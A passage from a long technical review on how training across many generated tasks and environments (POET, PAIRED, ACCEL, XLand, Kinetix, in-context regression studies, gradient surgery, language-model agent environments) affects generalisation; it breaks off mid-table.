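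Shared structure mattered even more for generalisation. The circuits did better on new goals only when those goals had the same form as the old ones, and the gene network's new bodies recombined familiar features. Core War is a somewhat harder test because people had written the opponents for their own purposes, but the rules of the game never changed. In the circuit and gene-network experiments, the researchers had built the shared structure into the goals. A natural environment may not have such structure, or a population may not meet enough examples to learn it.

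These simulated worlds also exclude some important alternatives. Kumawat's team made the trade-off between environments so strong that generalists could not evolve, and their organisms had neither sensors nor sexual reproduction. In Core War, the language model that proposed changes had learned from a vast amount of human writing, so the search began with knowledge that biological mutation lacks. The opposing warriors did not adapt in return, and no warrior contained more than 100 instructions.

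Most of these experiments drew their goals from a list the researchers fixed in advance. Once a population has mastered the list, selection no longer favors further improvement. Later systems such as POET and XLand address this limit by generating new tasks during training.

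## Can a system that keeps inventing new tasks produce a general agent?

A learner stops learning from a fixed set of tasks once it has mastered every task that isn't far too hard. Open-ended learning tries to avoid this by generating new tasks as the learner improves. *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes the goal as a process that keeps producing and solving increasingly diverse and complex challenges for as long as it has computing power.

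A simple measure of how much a task can teach is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to choose training tasks. It is zero when all attempts fail or all succeed, and it peaks at 0.25 when half succeed. At 90% success it falls to 0.09, so the system needs to find harder tasks.

### Three ways to choose the next task

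*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated two-legged walkers that cross them. It starts with a flat course and one walker. When a walker does well, POET makes altered copies of its course, for example with wider gaps or taller stumps. It keeps a copy only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, and it gives priority to the most unusual copies. A walker solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230. Each course has its own walker, but POET regularly tries walkers on other courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

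These transfers were essential. In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to move in a crouch. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. When the team left the crouching walker on the flat course for 3,000 rounds of training, it never stood up and reached only 309. Fasanello and colleagues suspected that changing conditions had helped their yeast escape a similar dead end.

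Without transfers, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses. Training new walkers directly on three of POET's courses also failed, with best scores of 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles because they lost 100 points for falling. Gradually building up to a chosen course often worked for easier courses but not for harder ones. None of these controls used randomly chosen courses, so they don't show how much POET's rule for choosing courses contributed. POET also produces a collection of specialists, one for each course.

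PAIRED trains a single learner and chooses its tasks by regret, the difference between the best achievable score and the learner's score. The best achievable score is usually unknown, so Dennis, Jaques and colleagues trained a second agent and used its score instead (*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, 2020). A third program, the generator, places the walls, start and goal of a maze. It earns reward for mazes that the second agent solves and the learner does not.

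| Maze | Learner's score | Second agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One wall in the way | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Long, winding route | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the generator for regret, the second agent's score minus the learner's, rules out impossible mazes because neither agent can solve them. A generator rewarded only for lowering the learner's score would do as well with an impossible maze as with a solvable one that the learner fails. Regret also favours the easiest maze that the learner fails, because the second agent scores more when it finishes sooner.

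Dennis and colleagues then tested the learners on mazes that a person had designed. The PAIRED learner solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another called Maze in 18%. A learner trained on random mazes never solved Labyrinth, though it did well in simpler rooms. A learner trained against a generator built only to lower its score solved Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved Maze. The team also proved that if all three programs in PAIRED reach a stable point, the learner's worst-case regret is as small as possible, but training may never reach that point.

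*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which edits existing tasks instead of training a generator to make new ones. ACCEL starts with simple tasks such as empty rooms, keeps those with the highest estimated regret, makes small random changes to them, and keeps the altered versions that also have high regret. It estimates regret from how far the learner's results exceed the learner's own predictions, so it doesn't need a second agent. The method assumes that a slightly altered task will have similar regret, in which case one useful task leads to many others.

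In mazes much larger than those used in training, the ACCEL learner succeeded 53% of the time. The learner trained with Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which also keeps high-regret tasks but finds them only by random sampling, succeeded 25% of the time. Learners trained by PAIRED or on random mazes failed. On obstacle courses like POET's, ACCEL reached nearly 75% of the best possible score, almost three times PLR's result, and learners trained on randomly chosen courses did worse than PLR.

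Parker-Holder and colleagues also compared ACCEL's single walker with POET's specialists. The ACCEL walker had low success rates on six extremely hard courses based on ones POET had solved. The comparison was inexact because each POET specialist had practised on one fixed layout, while the ACCEL walker faced new layouts with the same settings. Still, the team expects a trade-off in which specialists may solve harder courses but a generalist can handle a larger number of courses.

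### XLand

DeepMind's XLand applied automatic task choice to a much larger set of tasks. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built each task from three parts:

- **The world** is a three-dimensional landscape of floors and ramps, with movable objects and starting positions for the players.
- **The game** gives each player a goal made up of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's is not to be seen.
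- **The co-players** are other agents, with goals of their own that the learner cannot see.

A learner can need to behave differently with a different co-player, even in the same world and game. Suppose the learner gets reward for holding either a purple or a yellow sphere. If the other player takes the purple one, the learner should go for the yellow one.

In XLand, the controls and physics are always the same, so a skill learned in one task can help in another. Layouts and goals vary smoothly, so a small change to either usually changes the task's requirements only slightly. The circuits that Parter and colleagues evolved also depended on such shared structure, but XLand's range of tasks is far larger. A world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts, and XLand has more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

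Most of these tasks are too easy or too hard for any given learner. So before using a task, the system has the learner and a program that acts at random each try it ten times. It accepts the task if the learner rarely scores high but usually beats the random program, and the random program does badly.

The thresholds for these tests also change. Several agents train at once with different thresholds, and worse agents are replaced by copies of better ones with slightly altered thresholds. The team trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. In later generations, the accepted tasks became more competitive and involved stronger opponents, although nobody had specified this.

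The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. Stooke and colleagues tested it on 1,678 combinations of world and game that it had not seen in training, each with seven different co-players. It earned some reward in 95% of the tasks, and the team found that the rest were impossible even for people.

Choosing tasks to match the learner's ability made a large difference. Sampling tasks uniformly instead cut performance at the 10th percentile, which reflects the tasks an agent does worst on, by about 65%. Training on a vast range of tasks was therefore not enough by itself.

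### What "generally capable" meant

The team defined "generally capable" loosely. They wanted an agent that failed completely on as few tasks as possible, was competent on as many as possible, and had broad rather than narrow ability. They compared agents' scores at each percentile, from the worst task up to the median. One agent counted as better than another only if it scored at least as high at every percentile and higher at one or more. An agent that mastered 40% of the tasks and scored nothing on the rest would lose to an agent with modest scores on all of them.

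In the later generations, a simplified version of this comparison also determined which agents replaced others. XLand's agents therefore became generalists partly because the scoring rule directly favoured breadth.

The 95% figure reflects a low standard, because an agent scored some reward if it satisfied its goal for just one of the 900 time steps in a game. The team also measured scores relative to those of earlier trained agents. The final agent's median of 112% shows that it usually outperformed those agents, but not how close it came to perfect play. All the tests took place inside XLand, so calling the agent "generally capable" does not imply ability at language, mathematics or other video games.

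Some of the strongest evidence of useful general skill came from training the agent further on a set of hand-made tasks, for another 100 million steps (about 30 minutes) on each. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the highest possible score. New agents given the same amount of training averaged 9% and scored zero on most of the tasks.

### Learning within a few tries

The next version of XLand rewarded agents for learning during a task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules that changed what objects did. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they came close together. Some rules were hidden, so the agent had to discover them by experimenting.

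Their Adaptive Agent, or AdA, had between one and six tries at each training task. The world reset after each try, but the agent kept its memory. The rules stayed the same across tries at a task and changed between tasks, much like the conditions in which Stephens expected animals to evolve learning. In tests, the agent's weights stayed fixed, so any improvement between tries had to come from its memory.

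AdA improved with more tries on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks, and kept improving for up to 13 tries. Its first try was still as good as that of an agent trained with only one try per task. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved at least as quickly as human players. The comparison of overall scores is less reliable because the players reported lag in the game.

The team also varied the training to find out what mattered:

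| What changed | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of available tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave better scores, especially for the larger model |
| Model size | 6 to 265 million weights in the main network | Larger models did better, especially with more tries |
| Memory length | About 600 to 4,200 time steps | Longer memory helped, especially with more tries |
| Choice of tasks | Uniform sampling or two kinds of selection | Both kinds of selection did much better than uniform sampling |

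Larger models, longer memories and the larger task pool all helped most on the tasks that were hardest for the agent. Bauer and colleagues think that a large model is more likely to overfit a small task pool, even one with 200 million tasks. Simple tasks also limited the benefit of a larger model.

These results required more than a wide range of tasks. A plain recurrent network, which has to compress its past into a running summary, failed to adapt. Networks that could look back at separate moments in memory did much better. The largest model also did badly when it trained from scratch, and it overtook a smaller model only after first learning to imitate that model. An environment that favours learning can therefore fail to produce it if the learner's design or starting point is unsuitable.

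### Physics puzzles and generated worlds

Kinetix tests whether an agent trained on random tasks can learn skills that are useful on tasks people design. Each task is a two-dimensional scene of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, in which the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Walking robots, grasping arms and pinball can all be set up as tasks with this goal.

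Matthews and colleagues trained agents on tens of millions of randomly generated scenes, then tested them on 74 scenes designed by hand. The agents solved most of the small scenes and some of the medium ones without any practice on them. Progress on large scenes was slow and uneven, perhaps because random scenes with more parts are more often impossible. When allowed to practice on a chosen scene, trained agents did much better than new ones, and sometimes solved scenes on which ordinary training failed completely.

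In preliminary tests in Kinetix, neither PLR nor ACCEL did better than choosing scenes at random, so their success in mazes and on obstacle courses does not carry over to every set of tasks. Kinetix instead chose scenes by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a scene. This excludes every scene that the agent never solves.

More recent work replaces hand-written task generators with models that generate whole worlds. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that follows instructions and pursues goals in many three-dimensional virtual worlds. It could also act in new photorealistic worlds generated by Google DeepMind's Genie 3 model. It improved there using only experience it generated itself. The agent's memory of its past actions is still fairly short.

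These worlds aren't limited to one fixed set of building blocks, but they make the agent's success harder to explain. *SIMA 2* presents its agent as a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) that can also reason and hold a conversation. That earlier training may contribute as much to the agent's ability in unfamiliar worlds as its practice in virtual ones does. AdA and the Kinetix agents started without such knowledge, so they are better evidence of what agents can learn from the tasks themselves.

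### Do the agents generalise beyond the space their designers laid out?

One objection is that these agents generalise only within a space that people designed. Every XLand task has the same physics, and POET's courses contain only a few kinds of obstacle. The hand-made Kinetix scenes were new to the agents, but the random generator could in principle have produced any of them. In a related argument, Wang and colleagues said that endless competition at one fixed task, such as Go, will never produce a system that writes poetry or invents mathematics. They concluded that the environment, and eventually the reward, must change too, but POET's reward stayed the same.

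Several failures support the objection. The XLand agent fell into a chasm and got stuck, probably because its training worlds contained nowhere it could be trapped. AdA failed a task that people could do, which required using one object as a tool to move another. This kind of tool use is extremely rare in XLand. Human demonstrations helped AdA with some tasks but could not make up for gaps in its training. In one version of the ACCEL experiment, walkers trained without stairs later managed them only 12% of the time, compared with 44% to 73% for each kind of obstacle they had practised on, though stairs may also be harder.

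In other results, agents did well on tasks beyond those they trained on. ACCEL succeeded on large mazes that allowed more than 5,000 steps, about ten times as many as the training mazes did. Successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a method that works in a maze of any size if its walls are all connected. XLand's agent trained with only one goal per game, but when the goal changed partway through, it did almost as well as an agent starting afresh.

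In one XLand test, the target was on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it, a situation that could not occur in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and climbed up it. This looks like tool use, but the slab may have landed there by luck, and the agent failed other tasks that required several ramps.

These agents can do some things outside their training space, so the objection is too strong if it denies this. But most of these successes extended something that training had already varied or rewarded, such as finding a route or pursuing a given goal. The agents often failed when a task depended on something that training had kept constant or rarely required. This is good evidence that a well-designed set of tasks can produce breadth and some generalisation, but much weaker evidence for the easy-path hypothesis,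 because people chose what could vary and which skills would be useful.

Further training can extend the range of tasks an agent can do. At first, XLand's agent could not lure another player onto a chosen floor, but after 30 minutes of training on that task it did so consistently. But a person had to supply that task, and the systems that generated their own tasks mostly produced new combinations of familiar parts. Language models might also propose new kinds of task, though the one that wrote opponents for Core War worked within fixed rules.

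## When does training on many tasks give one general skill, and when a bundle of narrow ones?

An agent that can do a thousand tasks may have one method that works for all of them, or a thousand separate methods and a way of choosing between them. An agent with separate methods may have nothing useful to try on an unfamiliar task. XLand and similar systems are too complicated for researchers to tell which kind of agent they have trained. Researchers have learned more from small networks, where they can vary the number of tasks and keep everything else the same.

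### What related tasks can share

Jonathan Baxter worked out in the 1990s how much a learner can gain from training on related tasks together. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, posted online in 2011) uses handwriting as one example. A program that recognises the letter A and one that recognises B both have to allow for tilted and shifted letters. A learner that trains on many letters together can learn this adjustment once and use it for all of them.

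Baxter considered a network with one part that all tasks share and a separate output part for each task. If the network learns n tasks together, the number of examples it needs of each task is roughly proportional to

a + b/n

where a is the cost of learning a task once the shared part is known, and b is the cost of learning the shared part. Suppose that a is 100 and b is 900. A single task then needs 1,000 examples, but ten tasks together need only 190 each. A new task from the same family needs only about 100, because the shared part is already in place. If a is 900 and b is 100, ten tasks need 910 examples each, so learning them together saves very little.

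In a small experiment in *Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, posted online in 2019), the inputs were strings of ten bits, and the correct answer for each task depended only on how many of the bits were 1. A network trained on one such task got every new string right, but the part meant to be shared across tasks did not distinguish strings with two, three and four 1s, because that task never required it. After training on 13 tasks, the shared part sorted the strings perfectly by their number of 1s. A network can therefore master one task without learning what would help with related ones.

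### Memorising game levels

Researchers used to train and test reinforcement-learning agents on the same game levels, which hid how much the agents had memorised. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game that can generate any number of levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000.

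Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to the 16 Procgen games. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels. Agents nearly always overfit strongly to small sets, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on the training levels. In a separate test, agents that always played the same levels in the same order seemed to make good progress, but when the order became random, they proved to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

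Beyond a certain number of levels, adding more of them often improved scores even on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because easier levels taught skills that helped with harder ones. Larger networks also did better on new levels.

### Recalling old tasks or solving new ones

These games show that variety helps, but it is hard to tell what method an agent has learned. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) chose a problem for which they could calculate both the best way to recall training tasks and the best way to solve new ones.

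Each task works like a shop with eight products whose prices are hidden. The network sees what was in each basket and the total on the bill, which contains a small random error, and has to predict the total for the next basket. Formally, a task is a list of eight random numbers, w, and each example pairs a list x with

y = w·x + noise

The network was a transformer, the type used in language models. It saw up to 16 examples from a task and had to work out the answer from them without any change to its weights.

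The recall method compares the examples with every training task and relies on the tasks that fit them best. The general method, called ridge regression, estimates the prices from the examples alone. In the invented case below, each task has one price, and the two training tasks have prices of 1 and 3. Each method takes the bills for one item and two items and predicts the bill for three.

| Task | Bills seen | Recall predicts | Ridge regression predicts | Correct answer |
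|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 3, from training | 3.4 and 6.4 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 9 |
| Price 5, new | 5.0 and 10.0 | 9.0 | 14.3 | 15 |

Recall works better on familiar tasks because it is unaffected by the errors in the bills, but it fails on the new task. The network trained only on a fixed list of tasks, so recall would have given it the best possible training score.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the recall method. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. To find where the balance changed, Raventós and colleagues trained the network on more examples without adding any tasks. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra training moved the network closer to recall. Above the threshold, it moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though recall would have given a better training score.

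Training reached the general solution here even though the narrow one scored better. Ngo had worried that the opposite might happen, with training settling on narrow tricks when a general solution would score better. The team suspects that something in the training process favours simpler solutions, and one method that solves all 30,000 tasks is much simpler than a list of them.

The number of tasks required was also fairly modest. It roughly doubled each time the number of prices doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, while the range of possible tasks grew exponentially. However, the tasks differed only in their prices and not in the kind of problem, so this is evidence of generalisation within a family of tasks.

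### The number of tasks and the size of the network

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) varied the number of tasks and the size of the network together. They started with images of handwritten digits and made each new task by scrambling the pixels in a fixed way and shuffling the labels. A "3" might become a pattern of grey dots labelled "7". The network saw a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next image.

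With few training tasks, the network memorised them all and gained nothing from the examples. With more, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing, so it improved only on familiar tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it learned from the examples even when the task was new. After training only on digits and seeing 99 examples, it labelled pictures of clothing correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. On small colour photographs, its accuracy was only 19%.

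A network given only one image at a time never made this change. The number of tasks it could fit grew only in proportion to its size, as expected if it stored each task separately. The general solution therefore required enough tasks, enough weights, and an input from which the network could learn the task.

In Raventós's experiment, by contrast, making a small network larger raised the number of tasks it needed to learn the general method. These results are compatible, because a network has to be large enough to hold a general method, but further capacity can also make memorising easier.

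### When the tasks keep changing

Both experiments used a fixed list of tasks. In *Temporal Task Diversity*, Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026) repeated the regression experiment with lists that changed during training. In some runs, all the tasks drifted slightly at every step, while in others, new tasks replaced old ones at random times.

When the tasks changed faster, the network needed fewer of them at any one time to learn the general method. With 32 tasks, it relied on recall when they were fixed or drifted very slowly, and moved towards ridge regression when they drifted faster. With slow drift, it kept updating its memorised tasks to match the current ones for hundreds of thousands of steps. Training became unstable when there were very few tasks and they changed very fast.

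The total number of tasks seen does not explain this, since many networks still relied on recall after seeing more tasks in total than the threshold for a fixed list. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The number of tasks seen recently may matter instead, because networks forget older ones. Or training may favour solutions that remain correct when the tasks change, because every update strengthens them, while memorised answers have to be learned again. To distinguish between these explanations, the team suggests cycling through a small fixed pool of tasks, which would make memorised answers go out of date without adding variety.

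### When one task's gain is another's loss

Tasks can also interfere with each other because they share weights, so a training update that helps one may harm another. Researchers call this gradient conflict. Formally, two tasks conflict when the angle between their gradients is more than 90 degrees.

In an invented network with two weights, Task A improves fastest if the first weight rises by 1 and the second stays the same. Task B improves fastest if the first weight falls by 2 and the second rises by 2. For a small step, the effect on a task is roughly the change in each weight times that task's own best change for that weight, summed over the two weights.

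| Update | First weight | Second weight | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for A | +1 | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Best for B | −2 | +2 | −2 | +8 |
| The two added together | −1 | +2 | −1 | +6 |
| After gradient surgery | +0.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +4 |

Adding the two updates worsens performance on A, because B's larger update outweighs A's. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced gradient surgery, which removes the part of each update that directly opposes the other. In the example, A's update becomes (+0.5, +0.5) and B's becomes (0, +2), and their sum helps both tasks.

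The plain sum still gives the larger total gain, 5 against 4.5, so conflict alone is not necessarily harmful. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict is harmful when one task's gradient is much larger than the other's and the error surface is sharply curved. The dominant task then improves less than the gradients predict, and the other task worsens more. Surgery raised performance by more than 30 percentage points on a set of reinforcement-learning tasks. But if two tasks require exactly opposite changes, surgery cancels both updates and neither task improves, so it cannot remove a real trade-off.

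### Training specialists first

Another remedy is distillation, in which researchers train a separate specialist for each task and then train one network to imitate them all. The specialists cannot interfere with one another, and imitation is usually more stable than trial and error. But Yu and colleagues point out that every specialist has to learn from scratch, which gives up the savings Baxter described.

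DeepMind's Gato (2022) showed early on how much one network could imitate. With the same weights, the transformer could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Its training covered 596 control tasks, according to *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (Kulak, 2026).

Kulak's own model learned by imitating specialists in about 3,000 environments, including driving, stock control and video games. It matched the specialists in about 1,000 of them and reached at least 80% of their performance in more than 1,600. Training the specialists and recording their behaviour took 12 weeks, while training the model took six days. Many of the environments are close variants of one another, so 3,000 overstates their variety. Kulak also tested the model mainly on environments from its training, and leaves open whether it learned strategies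 that carry over to other environments.

### Does scale remove interference?

Larger networks are a simpler remedy for interference between tasks. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain network with several designs meant to reduce interference, on sets of 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks. Once the plain network had as many weights as the special designs, it matched or beat them. The paper also cites earlier evidence that methods like gradient surgery do not clearly outperform ordinary training with good safeguards against overfitting. Further increases in size brought diminishing gains. Large networks trained on few tasks gradually became less able to learn, but training on more tasks reduced this problem.

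Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, trained networks with up to a billion weights across 283 tasks, including robot control and Atari games. They measured conflict between tasks directly and found that it became less frequent as the networks grew. Standard designs got worse as they grew, so the team had to stabilise the network and change the training method to keep tasks with large rewards from dominating.

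A larger network may have fewer conflicts because it has more room to keep its tasks apart, so fewer conflicts do not show that it has learned a general skill. Better evidence is that Nauman's networks learned new tasks faster than networks starting from scratch, and this advantage grew with the number of training tasks when the robots had the same kind of body. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) also reports that simulated humanoid robots did better when they trained on nine tasks at once than on four or one, with the same total amount of practice. Gradients for walking and running were more similar than those for walking and crawling, as one would expect if related movements share skills.

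Other recent results show less benefit from scale. Kulak's model improved greatly from 32 million to 308 million weights but little more at 736 million, although the largest version trained with smaller batches. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), networks learned nine annotation tasks by imitation. Average performance peaked at 46.3% with 95 million weights and fell to 36.1% with 320 million.

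Such limits also have causes other than interference. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that even on single tasks, where no other task could interfere, larger networks gained little or nothing unless training also taught them to predict what would happen next. Scale does seem to reduce interference when the training method is suitable, but researchers have not eliminated it. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026) still describes multitask learning as often limited by negative transfer, in which training on one task worsens performance on another.

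### Three possible outcomes

A 2026 classification predicts what a network will learn when its training alternates between situations, based on how easily the network can tell the situations apart and how much useful structure they share.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Much shared structure | One shared mechanism | One shared mechanism |
| Little shared structure | Conditional policy | Endless overwriting |

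Suppose training rewards a language model for short answers in programming and long ones in conversation. The two situations are easy to tell apart, so the model can learn both styles and switch between them. If training instead rewards short answers one week and long ones the next, for the same kinds of questions, nothing in a question indicates which style to use, and each week's training undoes the previous week's. Good grammar helps in every case, so the model can use one mechanism for it.

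Evolution produces similar outcomes. Plasticity corresponds to a conditional policy, and the Avida programs that mutated back and forth between two forms are an example of overwriting.

The researchers who proposed this classification have not yet tested it, and its two factors are probably not enough. In the changing regression experiment, all the tasks had the same structure, so one mechanism could have solved them. Yet when the tasks changed slowly, the network kept overwriting what it had memorised. The pace of change and the number of tasks therefore also matter. The researchers accept that pace matters but count it as part of the pressure to share structure.

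### Telling a generalist from a switchboard

A policy that switches between narrow strategies can look like a single general skill if we only observe its behavior. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that controls pairs of warehouse robots. In a large, sparse warehouse, the robots moved quickly to find the right shelf. In a crowded one, where a collision ended the task, the model used a different strategy. It may have learned two separate strategies and when to use each, or it may have learned one rule that accounts for crowding.

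Testing a system on cases between its training tasks could help distinguish a switchboard from a single rule. For the warehouse, this would mean trying a range of moderately crowded layouts. A switchboard would probably change abruptly between its two strategies at some point, whereas a single rule should adjust gradually. Raventós and colleagues ran a similar test by blending pairs of training tasks. After training on 32 tasks, their network did badly on the blends, just as the recall method would. After training on 32,768, it did as well as ridge regression even halfway between two tasks.

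Kirsch's three stages suggest a second test, which is to give the system more examples of a task and see whether it improves. If extra examples help only on familiar tasks, the system is probably using them to identify a task it already knows. If they help on new tasks too, it must be learning something from them.

Researchers can also look inside the network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces the circuits that small transformers use to memorise and to generalise, and identifies a component that recognises which task the network is facing. This component alone doesn't show that the network has learned a bundle of narrow skills, because the paper also describes a way of generalising that relies on an internal summary of the task. How the network processes a task after recognising it matters just as much, and researchers could test this by disabling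 parts of the network and checking whether performance drops on one task or on all of them.

Many systems will probably combine general and narrow skills. A general agent may need to recognise its situation before applying a general skill, and a specialised part may cover a wide range of cases. For most purposes, the useful question is how far performance extends beyond the training tasks.

### Spare capacity in networks and genomes

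Evolution, like training, may produce either memorised or general solutions. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, uses a finding called double descent to argue that spare capacity favours general solutions in both neural networks and genomes.

Suppose five measurements lie close to a straight line, with small errors. A line has two adjustable numbers and captures the trend well. A curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through every point, but in only one way, so it has to bend to fit the errors and may be badly wrong between the points. A model with a thousand adjustable numbers can fit the points with many different curves, and training tends to find a smooth one. As models grow, their error on new data can therefore fall, rise to a peak where they have just enough capacity to fit the training data exactly, and then fall again.

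Frank gives several explanations for the second fall. Simple solutions take up more of the space of possible settings, so a search is more likely to find them. Spare capacity also lets a system fit accidental details without distorting the main pattern. Finally, the remaining errors are spread over many small mismatches, so an unfamiliar case is less likely to expose a large one.

Frank compares the connections that control when genes are active to a neural network's weights, and past environments to its training data. He predicts that yeast, whose gene regulation is more complex, should generalise better than bacteria, and that multicellular organisms should do better still. He also expects older genetic circuits to generalise better than recent ones, because double descent can also happen over time. A learner may improve on new cases, get worse as it memorises, and improve again with further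 training.

The article offers these as predictions and contains no new data. They will be hard to test by comparing existing species, since yeast and bacteria differ in much more than the complexity of their gene regulation. Some of the theory is about gradient training, which searches differently from mutation, although the point about simple solutions taking up more space could apply to both.

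Simulations could test the idea more directly by varying the number of possible connections in an evolving gene network. The closest evidence so far is mixed, since Kouvaris's network generalised best with a penalty on connections. Frank might reply that such a penalty prevents the peak in error that spare capacity would otherwise overcome, and that evolution usually penalises complexity less strongly.

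In Raventós's experiments, a network trained on too few tasks first moved towards the general method and then settled on recall, and training four times as long did not reverse this. Making a small network larger also increased the number of tasks it needed to learn the general method. Spare capacity may therefore favour general solutions only when the environment is varied enough.

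## Which training environments make language-model agents more general?

Most networks in those experiments started with random weights, so they learned everything they could do from the experiments' tasks. A language-model agent has already learned from text that includes manuals, program code and forum posts about broken printers, so it can often make a sensible attempt at a task it has never practised.

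Developers usually train the model further in two stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples, often produced by a stronger model. Then it undergoes reinforcement learning in environments such as a simulated online shop, where one attempt can take many searches and clicks.

The reinforcement-learning algorithms in this section measure each attempt against others at the same task by giving it an advantage

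A = (R − mean)/s

where R is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation s are those of all the attempts at that task. If two of eight attempts succeed and score 10, while the rest score 0, the successful attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the failed ones −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

Training a model through practice works only if it sometimes succeeds. In the Meta-led study *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that at first almost never succeeded in either WebShop, a shopping environment, or SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Twenty rounds of practice in WebShop raised its success rate there to 34.4%, but extensive practice in SciWorld achieved almost nothing until the model had imitated expert demonstrations.

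Environments therefore act on breadth that the model already has. They can add to it, but they can also erode it.

### Do more environments help?

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest gains from adding environments. They built 1,978 environments, each combining a database with tools for reading or changing it. Other AI agents collected the data from the web, wrote the tools and generated the tasks. The tasks took more than 20 turns on average.

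The team trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on increasing numbers of these environments. It then tested the model on tasks from outside the collection, covering airline customer service, database work, web search and long exchanges with tools. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. The gains were large up to 500 environments and smaller after that.

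This is good evidence that the whole training process worked, but weaker evidence about the effect of adding environments. The score at zero environments matches the plain Qwen3-8B model's, so the rise probably includes the effect of 40,000 demonstrations from a stronger model, which the agent imitated before it practised. The team also doesn't mention keeping the amount of practice fixed as it added environments. About half of the rise in the average came from web search, where the score went from 7% to 47%.

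Training also made the model worse at a set of simpler tool calls, lowering its score from 90.2% to 83.3%. For a model with 14 billion weights, the score fell from 90.0% to 82.3%.

Dong and colleagues also chose new tasks to suit the agent, as POET and XLand did. A diagnostic program looked for patterns in the agent's failures, and the team generated tasks aimed at those weaknesses. After two rounds, the larger model's score on database work had risen from 29.5% to 38.1%. Each round also gave the model more practice, so the targeting may not explain the whole gain.

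Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, tried to separate the effect of the number of environments from that of the amount of data. Their agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The 110 environments are 16 desktop programs and 94 imitation web applications, such as an email service that a program can reset after each attempt.

For this comparison, the team trained a model by imitation, because reinforcement learning would have cost too much. One version learned from 3,000 demonstrations in 10 environments, another from 3,000 in 80 environments, and a third from 6,000 in the same 80. On OSWorld, which tests agents on real desktop software, going from 10 environments to 80 improved performance modestly, and doubling the demonstrations improved it much more.

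The comparison shows that variety helped a little when the amount of data stayed the same. It cannot support the team's conclusion that more data alone could not replace the variety, because no version learned from 6,000 demonstrations in 10 environments. Such a version might have done nearly as well as the third, or might have gained nothing from the extra data.

Reinforcement learning on a larger part of the collection produced some generalisation. A 35-billion-parameter model improved from 40.8% to 44.5% on WebArena, a browser test whose sites were not among the training environments.

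Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, make the stronger claim that "task diversity drives generalization more than data quantity". They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on up to ten kinds of optimisation puzzle, such as finding a short route through many cities or packing the most valuable items into a bag. They then tested it on logic, mathematics, science questions and following instructions.

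| Training | Average on the other tests |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4 |
| Route-finding puzzles only, best setting | 52.9 |
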